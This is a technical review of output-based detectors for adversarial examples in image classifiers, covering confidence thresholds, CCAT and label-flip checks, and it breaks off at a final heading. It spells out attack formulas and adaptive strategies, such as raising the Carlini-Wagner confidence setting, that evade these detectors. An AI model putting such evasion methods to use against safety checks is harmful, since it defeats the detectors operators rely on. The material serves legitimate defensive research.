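# Detecting adversarial examples from predictions and confidence, and how attackers evade the checks

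## Classifier scores, adversarial examples and how detectors are judged

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that had labelled the picture correctly now mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported this effect in deep image classifiers and found that the same alteration can fool a second network trained on different pictures.

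Some researchers have tried to build classifiers that answer correctly despite the alteration. Others leave the classifier as it is and add a detector, which flags suspicious inputs for rejection or human review. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, say that researchers turned to detection because attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed. Some detectors use only the classifier's output: its label, its confidence, or the raw scores behind both. These detectors are easy to add. The one in *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), for example, needs only the classifier's scores.

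### From scores to a label

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive probabilities that sum to one. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, its softmax probability is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. A made-up classifier with three classes might produce the following values for an image.

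| Class | Logit | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.0 | 70.5% |
| Dog | 3.0 | 25.9% |
| Fox | 1.0 | 3.5% |

The label is "cat", and the classifier's confidence, meaning the softmax probability of the predicted class, is 70.5%. The log-odds between two classes is the difference between their logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Between cat and dog it is 1.0, so cat is about 2.7 times as probable as dog. Between cat and fox it is 3.0, so cat is about 20 times as probable as fox. The margin is the log-odds of the predicted class against the runner-up, here 1.0. The sign of a log-odds depends on the order of subtraction. Roth and colleagues subtract the predicted class's logit from the rival's, so their values start out negative.

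The decision boundary between cat and dog is the set of inputs at which those two classes tie for the highest score. If an alteration moved the logits to 3.5, 3.5 and 1.0, the picture would be on that boundary, with a margin of zero and a 48% probability for each of the two classes. The margin on a boundary is zero by definition, but the confidence can vary, from a third to a half when there are three classes.

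Confidence can also barely change when the log-odds change a lot. Logits of 10, 5 and 1 give a confidence of 99.3%, while logits of 20, 10 and 1 give 99.995%. The margin between the top two logits doubles from 5 to 10, but confidence rises by less than one percentage point. Confidence is also not the probability that a prediction is correct. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

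### What counts as a small change

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. Given a natural input x, a distance measure D and a small number ε, an altered input x′ is adversarial if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier mislabels x′. The definition assumes that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows. The attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack). Papers differ on whether the classifier must have labelled x correctly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) keeps the core of the definition, describing a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real example that makes the model give the wrong output.

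The distance is usually a norm of the perturbation x′ − x. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The two norms can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white gives 1.0 on both. An L-infinity limit therefore permits faint changes everywhere, while an L2 limit permits a few strong ones. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledge that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. Carlini and colleagues defend the norms by arguing that a model that fails within these tight limits will almost certainly fail against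 less restricted attackers too.

A linear model is the easiest place to see why such small changes suffice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. With 3,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.05 and an ε of 0.03, the score rises by 4.5. If that score is the log-odds of dog against cat, the rise is more than enough to overcome the cat's margin of 1.0. The effect of the perturbation grows with the number of inputs, while its L-infinity norm stays at 0.03.

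### Attacks with a budget and attacks of minimum size

In the attacks that matter for detection, the attacker either limits the perturbation to a size ε and degrades the classifier's prediction as much as possible within that limit, or looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest budget attack. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the input, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel makes the correct label less likely. The attacker then moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the method, demonstrated it with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces their picture, which the classifier labels "panda"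 with 57.7% confidence before the attack and "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after it.

FGSM is fast but crude, since the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide by the end of the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start from a random point within the budget, then repeatedly step in the direction of the gradient's sign, moving the result back to the edge of the permitted region whenever it falls outside. They restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of five test images per dataset, and the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other attacks relying on gradients alone would not do much better, but they did not prove it.

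*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes a minimum-size attack. At each step the attacker treats the classifier as linear around the current image and estimates the L2 distance to each rival class's boundary. That distance is the log-odds against the rival divided by the length of the difference between the two logits' gradients. The nearest boundary may not belong to the runner-up. Suppose the log-odds of cat are 1.0 against dog and 3.0 against fox, and the gradient differences have lengths 4 and 20. The dog boundary is then 1.0/4 = 0.25 away and the fox boundary 3.0/20 = 0.15 away, so the attacker moves towards fox. The attacker moves to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes, and repeats until the label changes, with a final overshoot of 2% to cross the boundary. On one network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, the average perturbation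 was 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, against 12% for FGSM. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, which works within an L-infinity limit. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the true minimum.

Carlini and Wagner treat the same search as an optimisation problem. In the L2 version of their attack, the attacker minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class, cut off at zero. For a cat picture with a cat logit of 4.0 and a target dog logit of 3.0, ℓ starts at 1.0. Once the dog logit equals the highest other logit, ℓ is zero and raising the dog logit further doesn't reduce it, so the distance term keeps the image close to the original. A binary search finds a suitable constant c. In this basic form, the classifier barely favours dog in the result, but the attacker can use a further setting to require higher confidence.

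These attack designs produce very different scores. A minimum-size attack on the cat picture might end at logits of 3.4, 3.5 and 1.0, giving the label "dog" with a margin of 0.1 and a confidence of 50%. PGD with a large budget continues after the label has changed and might end at 1, 7 and 1, giving "dog" with a confidence of 99.5%. A little random noise could easily change the first image's label back to "cat", but is much less likely to change the second's.

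### What a detector has to compare

In deployment, the defender receives only x′, not the clean original x, if there ever was one. A detector therefore cannot measure how much the attack changed the classifier's output. It can only compare the output on x′ with the outputs on altered copies of x′, made by adding noise or blurring, for example. Roth and colleagues describe noise used in this way as a "probing instrument".

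Researchers can compare x and x′ directly in experiments because they made the attack and kept the original. A direct comparison is also possible when someone has stored a trusted reference, such as a registered copy of a document. If the received file should match the reference exactly, comparing the files is simpler than comparing classifier outputs. The outputs are useful when legitimate copies also differ, for example after recompression or a new scan. An experiment in which the label changed between the original and attacked image shows that the attack succeeded, but it doesn't show whether the attack could be detected in the ordinary case, where there is no original or reference to compare against.

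Probes disturb clean inputs too, so the detector has to judge by how much an input is disturbed. It computes a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

### Hits, false alarms and rare attacks

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate is very informative alone. Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that, on CIFAR-10, two detectors trained on adversarial examples could catch 70% of attacks only by flagging 40% of clean images. Researchers commonly fix the false positive rate first. Roth and colleagues set thresholds for a maximum rate, such as 1%, and then report how many attacks the detector catches.

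AUROC summarizes the trade-off between a detector's true positive rate and false positive rate in one number, the area under the curve that plots the first against the second at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. If three adversarial inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the adversarial input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC includes thresholds that no operator would use and doesn't reflect how common attacks are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that it is not ideal when one class is far more frequent than the other.

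When attacks are very rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. If 1 input in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, then out of a million inputs, 100 are attacks and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs, so the operator faces about 100 false alarms for each real one. To get one false alarm for each real one, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. If instead a tenth of all inputs were attacks, the same detector would give eleven real alarms for each false one. Accuracy alone is misleading here, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate in the first case.

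Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that intrusion detection needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the base-rate fallacy still affects cybersecurity. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks were 2% of the total and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of difficult harmless cases. Image detectors may well have a similar problem, because researchers usually measure false positives on good-quality test photographs, while real traffic includes dark, noisy and badly compressed ones. Carlini and colleagues point out that in some settings a system must still classify such noisy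 inputs correctly.

### Oblivious and adaptive attacks

A true positive rate also depends on what the attacker knew. An oblivious attack targets only the classifier, while an adaptive attack uses knowledge of the detector to try to fool both. Carlini and Wagner use the terms "zero-knowledge" and "perfect-knowledge" for adversaries, while Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, use "oblivious" and "white-box". "White-box" is ambiguous, because some papers use it for an attacker who has full access to the classifier but may still be oblivious to the detector.

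A detector can perform far better against oblivious attacks, which don't take it into account, than against attacks designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner tested a digit classifier with an extra output class reserved for adversarial inputs. It flagged 98.5% of oblivious attacks. When they ran the same algorithm against the defended network, the attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Carlini and colleagues call defence against an unaware attacker "an absolute bare-minimum" that is no evidence of strength against later attacks.

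There is no standard adaptive attack, because each has to fit its defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) follows roughly the same steps for each of thirteen defences. It looks for a likely weak point, writes a loss function that exploits it, chooses a method of minimising that loss, and revises the loss and the method after seeing what went wrong. Carlini and colleagues hold that a defender cannot reasonably expect to keep the algorithm secret from an attacker, only a small and replaceable part of it, as with a cryptographic key. A detector that probes its inputs with noise can keep its fresh random draws secret, but the defender has to assume that the attacker knows the distribution they come from.

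## Using the confidence of a single prediction

The output-based detector that needs the least computation runs the classifier once and checks the confidence of its prediction. It makes no altered copies of the input, so it adds almost no computation to classification itself. An image pushed across a decision boundary should, in theory, get a less confident prediction than an ordinary photograph. Whether it does depends largely on how far past the boundary the attacker pushes it.

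### Three scores from one forward pass

The simplest rule flags any input whose confidence falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed confidence as a baseline for finding misclassified inputs, and later researchers have struggled to improve on it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) compared confidence with other scores on sixteen combinations of network and dataset. Confidence averaged an AUROC of 0.876 for separating correct from incorrect predictions on clean images, and no other score averaged higher.

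Confidence is only one entry of the softmax vector. Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the whole vector from the uniform distribution, in which each of the K classes has probability 1/K. This divergence equals log K + Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero for a uniform vector and log K when one class has all the probability, so a small value is suspicious. Since log K is fixed, ranking inputs from smallest to largest divergence is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest entropy.

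*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) uses the ratio of the second-highest probability to the highest. If a classifier gives "dog" 60% and "cat" 15%, the ratio is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. A ratio near one means the top two classes are almost tied. The ratio equals e^(−margin), so rejecting inputs with a ratio above 0.25 is the same as rejecting those with a margin below log 4, or about 1.39.

The three versions of the cat picture from the previous section get the following scores.

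| Version | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Confidence | Distance from uniform | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.0, 3.0, 1.0 | 70.5% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Minimum-size attack | 3.4, 3.5, 1.0 | 50.3% | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| PGD with a large budget | 1.0, 7.0, 1.0 | 99.5% | 1.06 | 0.002 |

Compared with the clean picture, the minimum-size attack looks more suspicious on every score and the PGD attack looks less suspicious. A ratio limit of 0.25 would also reject the clean picture, which would be a false alarm. Lu and colleagues used that limit on CIFAR-10, where it rejected 7.22% of ordinary images.

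### Attacks that continue past the boundary

SafetyNet uses the ratio rule to supplement its main detector, which looks for unusual patterns of activity in the classifier's late layers. Lu and colleagues noticed that this detector tended to miss attacks with low confidence, which a ratio rule can catch. DeepFool, for example, produces low-confidence images because it stops just after the label changes. When Lu and colleagues adapted it to evade the main detector as well, the ratio rule rejected 63.22% of the resulting images, which had an average confidence of 73.7%, compared with 95.5% for clean images.

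The rule did much worse when combined with a different detector, a small neural network attached to the classifier. This detector was easier to fool, so two of the attacks could evade it and still reach an average confidence of about 96%. The ratio rule rejected only 3.98% and 5.50% of the images from these two attacks, which was lower than its rejection rate for clean images.

In *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe a general pattern in which stronger perturbations go with higher confidence. They measure confidence by how far the top logit exceeds the second-highest, which this report calls the margin. They compared 500 clean images with images from several attacks. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), an attack that makes very slight changes, produced low margins that were distinguishable from those of clean images, while PGD produced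 high margins. This comparison can't isolate the effect of perturbation size, because the attacks also had different aims. Chen and colleagues also mention that the EAD attack made slight changes but its confidence was "not quite low". Their detector combines confidence information with a search for traces in the pixels. A version that used only the logits reached 75.75% accuracy on DDN and 60.61% on the Carlini–Wagner attack, while the full detector reached 91.47% and 96.05%.

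The Carlini–Wagner attack also lets the attacker choose the lead directly. In its basic form, the term ℓ(x′) stops falling once the target class draws level with its closest rival. The confidence setting, κ, moves that stopping point:

ℓ(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ)

Here t is the target class and the z's are the logits of x′. Setting κ to 0 gives the basic form. With κ = 5, ℓ keeps falling until "dog" leads every other class by five logits. For K classes, the confidence is then at least 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−κ)), which is 94% when K = 10. A lead just above 1.39 logits passes SafetyNet's ratio limit. A higher κ requires a larger perturbation, because the picture has to move further from the boundary.

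Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, tested detectors on attacks with a mixture of confidence levels. They used an untargeted version of the objective, which requires some wrong class to outscore the true class by the chosen amount. A second wrong class can score almost as high as the first, so a large lead over the true class doesn't guarantee high confidence.

Yang and colleagues' own detector needs many forward passes. It blanks out each pixel in turn, records how much the predicted class's probability falls, and measures how widely those falls vary. They vary more for attacked images near the decision boundary than for clean ones. The detector failed on the mixed-confidence attacks, as did several published detectors that examine the classifier's internal layers. Yang and colleagues concluded that earlier descriptions of adversarial examples may hold only near the boundary.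 They then applied the same measurement to the middle layers, where they still found signs of uncertainty when the final output was confident. A detection rate measured on minimum-size attacks alone may therefore be a poor guide to the same detector's performance against an attacker who raises κ.

### When attacked images look more certain than clean ones

PGD usually pushes images well past the decision boundary. Kalita and Singh ran an oblivious ten-step PGD attack against fourteen CIFAR-10 classifiers and used maximum softmax probability to separate attacked images from clean ones. The AUROC was 0.370 at an L-infinity budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. These figures are better evidence that confidence rises with perturbation strength than Chen and colleagues' comparison, because they come from one attack at three budgets.

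An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score usually ranks an attacked image and a clean image in the wrong order. At 8/255, a random attacked image had lower confidence than a random clean image in only about 2.3% of pairs. In nearly all the others, the classifier was more confident about the attacked image. This happens because the attacker keeps lowering the true class's probability after the label has changed, and most of that probability moves to a wrong class.

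Reversing the threshold to flag the most confident inputs would turn the AUROC of 0.023 into 0.977, but the reversed detector would miss the minimum-size attacks that the original one catches. It would also be weak against small budgets, with an AUROC of only 0.630 at 2/255. Its false alarms would fall on the clean images the classifier is most certain about, which are usually the ones it gets right. An attacker who can set κ could still evade a detector that flags both extremes by aiming for the middle of the range, where many clean images lie.

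Reversing the threshold would also make the score much worse at its other tasks. On the same classifiers, maximum softmax probability separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.890, and correct from incorrect predictions on clean images with an AUROC of 0.920. Reversal would lower these to 0.110 and 0.080.

A very strong attack can produce only moderate confidence. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, raised the logits of two wrong classes together. The confidence stayed near 0.6 because the two classes shared almost all the probability, while the logits kept growing and the images became more likely to fool a second network. A reversed threshold would miss such images.

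Ozbulak and colleagues also showed that once confidence rounds to exactly 1, it no longer reflects further growth in the top logit. Three of their attacked images all had a confidence of 1, but their top logits were roughly 100, 500 and 4,000. No genuine image in the ImageNet validation set, a standard collection of photographs, exceeded about 52 on the same network. Ozbulak and colleagues suggest checking for extreme logits as a first line of defence. This would catch careless attacks, but an attacker who knows of the check can keep the top logit within the genuine range, for example at 40. Their attacks also didn't limit how visible the perturbation was, so attacks restricted to small perturbations may not be able to produce the most extreme logits.

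### Adversarial training makes confident mistakes rarer

Some researchers have instead changed the classifier's training so that its confidence remains informative under attack. They start from adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked versions of its training images. Mądry and colleagues' version minimises the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget, averaged over the training images.

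*Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (Wu, Jang and colleagues, 2018) explains why adversarial training should make confident mistakes rare. Suppose the model gives a wrong class a probability of p or more on some input within the attack budget. The true class then has a probability of at most 1 − p, so the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, is at least −log(1 − p). If the average worst-case loss is ρ, then by Markov's inequality, the share of images with such a confident mistake nearby is at most ρ / (−log(1 − p)).

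If the average worst-case loss ρ is 0.5, for example, the bound is 72% for p = 0.5, 22% for p = 0.9 and 11% for p = 0.99. So a network that still makes many mistakes under attack may make only a few with high confidence, and rejecting low-confidence predictions should remove many of the mistakes. The bound is less useful as a guarantee for a particular network, because ρ depends on the true worst-case losses and PGD may find only smaller ones.

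Wu and colleagues tested the rule on a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity perturbations of about 0.03. They attacked 1,000 images that the network classified correctly, using a version of PGD strengthened against the detector. For each image, the attack maximised the network's confidence in each wrong label separately and kept the most confident result. The table shows the share of images for which the attack produced a wrong prediction that the detector accepted.

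| L-infinity radius | No rejection | Reject below 0.90 | Reject below 0.99 | Clean images kept at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 3.8% | 75.4% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% | 76.5% |

At the smallest radius, confidence separates right from wrong predictions well, although the strictest threshold rejects over a quarter of the clean images. At 0.03, the radius used in training, confidence separates them much less well. Rejection barely helped an ordinary network even at 0.010, where the strictest threshold reduced the share of successful attacks only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

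In another experiment in the same paper, the result was more favourable: a modified Carlini–Wagner attack with radius 0.03 found mistakes with at least 90% confidence near only 26 of 300 random test images (about 9%). The strengthened PGD attack found them near 29.7% of images at the same radius and confidence, even though it was tested only on correctly classified images, which should, if anything, have lowered the figure. The first attack probably missed many confident mistakes, so its 9% is not a reliable estimate of how common they are.

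### Teaching low confidence on attacked images

Wu and colleagues suggested requiring correct answers only in a small neighbourhood of each image and encouraging low confidence outside it. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) introduced a method, CCAT, based on a similar idea. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give a confident, correct answer everywhere within the budget. Stutz and colleagues argue that a network cannot sensibly extend this behaviour to larger perturbations, since the surrounding region may contain images of other classes, but that it can extend uncertainty more easily.

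Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their usual labels. For the other half, the method finds a perturbation δ within the budget ε that maximises the probability of any wrong class. The network then learns, through the cross-entropy loss, to match a mixture of the true label and the uniform distribution:

target = λ · (true label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class), where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))¹⁰

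Because of the tenth power, the target for the true class falls steeply as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, it is 41% at a tenth of the perturbation budget, 10.1% at half the budget, and 10% at the full budget, the same as for every other class. Stutz and colleagues hope the network will also be unsure about larger perturbations and other kinds of attack, so that a confidence threshold can reject them. They support this with experiments but don't prove that it happens in real networks.

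They set the threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. Their adaptive attack is a version of PGD that maximises the confidence of a wrong class. It takes a step only if the step raises that confidence, and otherwise reduces the step size. They combined it with other attacks and kept the most confident adversarial example for each image. They measured robust error after rejection, which is calculated over the images that have at least one accepted version within the budget. It is the share of those images for which the classifier mislabels an accepted version.

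The table compares CCAT with ordinary adversarial training with the same mixture of clean and attacked images and the same rejection rule. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the L0 norm counts the changed pixels.

| Attack | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
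| L-infinity 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2, size 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| L1, size 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| L0, size 10 | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

CCAT does much better than ordinary adversarial training against the L2, L1 and L0 attacks, which neither network saw in training. It also makes fewer mistakes on clean CIFAR-10 images, 10.1% against 16.6% before any rejection. But on CIFAR-10 it does worse against the attack it trained on, and it offers almost no protection when that attack's budget doubles. Its error is also above 50% against every L1 and L2 attack in the CIFAR-10 columns, which is too high for reliable detection.

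CCAT is harder to attack than an ordinary adversarially trained network, so its error rates are easy to underestimate. On SVHN, the best single run of any attack produced an error of 23.6%, while all the runs combined produced 39.1%. For the ordinary network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) later found the same weakness in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*. They retrained CCAT on CIFAR-10, set a threshold that accepted 95% of the correctly classified images, and measured accuracy on the accepted images. CCAT's accuracy was 51.68% under 100-step PGD with ten restarts, but 34.21% under a multi-target attack, which tries different wrong classes as targets. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, kept 53.69% under the multi-target attack when it used confidence for rejection. CCAT's 34.21% accuracy corresponds to an error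 of about 66%, close to the worst-case 68.4% that Stutz and colleagues had reported, although the networks and thresholds differ. These results suggest that testing with PGD alone greatly overestimates CCAT's strength.

These error rates also leave out the correct classifications that are lost because CCAT trains the network to be unsure about slightly altered images, some of which it could have classified correctly. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that studies of rejection usually assign no penalty to rejecting perturbed inputs. They propose a penalty that never increases with the size of the perturbation, so that rejecting a nearly clean image can be penalized more than rejecting a heavily altered one. Their own method, which rejects inputs with inconsistent predictions, lowered the total loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3%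 relative to existing methods under strong adaptive attacks.

### Estimating the probability of the true label

An adversarially trained classifier often labels an attacked image correctly, and rejecting the image then serves little purpose. Pang and colleagues therefore try to reject wrong predictions, whether or not an attacker caused them. Their ideal score is true confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. If the classifier gives its predicted label a probability above one half, true confidence separates right from wrong predictions perfectly. It is above one half when the predicted label is the true one and below one half otherwise, because the probabilities of all the labels sum to one.

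The true label is unknown when the classifier is in use, so Pang and colleagues add a small network that takes the classifier's internal features as input and outputs a correction factor A between 0 and 1. Their score, rectified confidence, is the ordinary confidence multiplied by A. During training, a binary cross-entropy loss pushes this product towards the true confidence. The ideal factor is 1 for a correct prediction. If the classifier gives "dog" 80% and the true label "cat" 15%, the ideal factor is 0.15/0.80, or about 0.19, which makes the rectified confidence 0.15.

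A theorem shows that the method still works when A is slightly wrong. If A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, with ξ below 1, and the ordinary confidence C is above 1/(2 − ξ), then rectified confidence is above one half for correct predictions and below one half for wrong ones. The condition on C means that C(1 − ξ/2) is above one half. For a correct prediction, A is at least 1 − ξ/2, so rectified confidence is at least C(1 − ξ/2). For a wrong prediction, the true confidence is at most 1 − C and the error in A adds at most Cξ/2, so rectified confidence is at most 1 − C(1 − ξ/2), which is below one half. With ξ = 0.1, the theorem covers predictions with a confidence above about 53%.

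Pang and colleagues say that this prevents an attacker from fooling both the classifier and the rectified confidence check, but that holds only where A is accurate enough, and an attacker can search for inputs where it isn't. The defender can't check whether A is accurate enough on a new input, because ξ depends on the true label. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that only some inputs meet this condition, including about half of the adversarial ones in one experiment.

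The measured gains are small. On CIFAR-10, under PGD aimed only at the classifier, an adversarially trained network was 57.30% accurate on accepted images when it rejected by ordinary confidence and 58.21% when it rejected by rectified confidence. In a similar test with a ten-step attack, using the true confidence would have raised accuracy from 57.23% to 88.75%, so the learned correction achieves only a small part of the possible improvement. Adding this correction to CCAT raised accuracy under the multi-target attack from 34.21% to 36.48%.

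Pang and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks, and they report that their method still did better than the alternatives against five that targeted both the classifier and the rejection score. Another, a modified Carlini–Wagner attack, looked for the smallest perturbation that changed the label and gave the image a rejection score above the median for the training set. With rectified confidence on CIFAR-10, the L2 size of the perturbation rose from 0.87 for fooling the classifier alone to 3.28 for fooling both. The combined attack needed 2.70 and 2.42 for two rival detectors. The L-infinity results were closer, at 38.58 for rectified confidence and 37.54 for the better rival. A median threshold is very strict, since it would reject about half of the training images. An operator willing to reject only 5% of correct predictions would have to accept lower scores, and an attacker could probably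 evade that detector with a smaller perturbation.

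## Checking whether the predicted label changes

A confidence threshold fails against attacks that push an image well past the decision boundary, because the classifier gives the wrong label high confidence. Another kind of detector tests how easily the label changes. If the classifier labels a picture "dog" but labels a slightly blurred copy "cat", the original prediction was fragile. Clean images near a boundary can have fragile labels too, so the detector usually tests several copies and counts how many get a different label.

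### The basic procedure

The label-flip check has five steps.

1. Run the classifier on the received input and record the predicted label.
2. Apply K probes to the input, such as noise, blur or a small rotation, to make K altered copies.
3. Run the classifier on each copy.
4. Count the copies whose label differs from the recorded one.
5. Raise an alarm if the count reaches a threshold.

The defender sets the threshold on clean images. Suppose the detector checks K = 10 copies of each image and, out of 1,000 clean images, 940 keep their label on every copy, 40 get a different label on one copy, 15 on two, and 5 on three or more. A threshold of two changed labels would flag 20 clean images, a false positive rate of 2%, while a threshold of three would flag only 5, or 0.5%. A defender who can tolerate at most 1% would choose three. If an attacked image is labeled "dog" but four of its ten copies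 are labeled "cat", the detector flags it.

The check needs K + 1 forward passes, or 11 in this example, compared with one for a confidence threshold. With a single probe, it needs only two passes but has no threshold to adjust, so the false positive rate is the share of clean images whose label changes under that probe.

The share of predicted labels that a probe changes is hard to guess from how much the probe alters the picture. In Kalita and Singh's tests of four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, brightening the images by 10% changed 2.8% of the labels, while saving them as JPEG files at quality 75 changed 21.7%. Yet brightening moved the pixels about twice as far in L2 distance. A defender therefore has to measure each probe's effect on the classifier in use.

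### Deciding how many copies to test

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how often random changes to the input, such as different lighting or a covered rectangle, changed the label in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*. They made 1,000 altered copies of each of 500 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and did the same for attacked images. With the mildest changes, the label changed on 0.13% of the copies of clean, correctly classified digits, 4.86% of the copies of FGSM images and 10.41% of the copies of Carlini–Wagner images. At ten times the step size, the rates were 6.31%, 19.34% and 27.07%. The FGSM rate was therefore about 37 times the clean rate with the mildest changes, but only about three times with the strongest.

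Mild probes separate the two groups better in relative terms, but they cause so few changes that the detector may need many copies to see one. To avoid always running the maximum number, Wang and colleagues used a sequential probability ratio test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test compares a low rate of label changes, p₀, with a high one, p₁. After n copies with c changed labels, it computes

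ratio = [p₁ᶜ (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶜ] / [p₀ᶜ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶜ]

With both error limits set to 5%, the detector raises an alarm once the ratio reaches 19 and accepts the input once the ratio falls to 1/19. Suppose p₀ is 5% and p₁ is 20%. Each changed label multiplies the ratio by 4, and each unchanged label multiplies it by about 0.84. Three changes in a row bring the ratio to 64 and trigger an alarm, while an input whose label never changes passes after 18 copies. The calculation treats the copies as independent random draws, so it doesn't suit a short fixed list of probes.

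At its most sensitive setting on MNIST, the detector caught 96.9% of Carlini–Wagner attacks and 81% of FGSM attacks, with a false positive rate of 3.6%. It used an average of 13 copies for a Carlini–Wagner image and 132 for a clean one. Labels were much less stable on CIFAR-10, where they changed at average rates of up to about 24% for clean images and above 50% for attacked images. The detector caught 56.7% of Carlini–Wagner attacks and 71.3% of FGSM attacks there, with a false positive rate of 2%.

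The 5% error limits apply to the chance of wrongly concluding that the image's rate of label changes is high or low. They don't limit the chance of flagging a clean image, because a clean image can have a high rate, and flagging it is then not an error about the rate.

Many such images are ordinary mistakes by the classifier. Among unattacked images, the detector at the same settings flagged 69.2% of misclassified digits and 88.8% of misclassified CIFAR-10 images. Wang and colleagues count these as successes because they define an adversarial sample as any input that the classifier gets wrong. That definition makes sense for a system that should reject all doubtful predictions, but an operator looking for attackers would have to count these detections as false alarms.

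### Changing the classifier instead of the input

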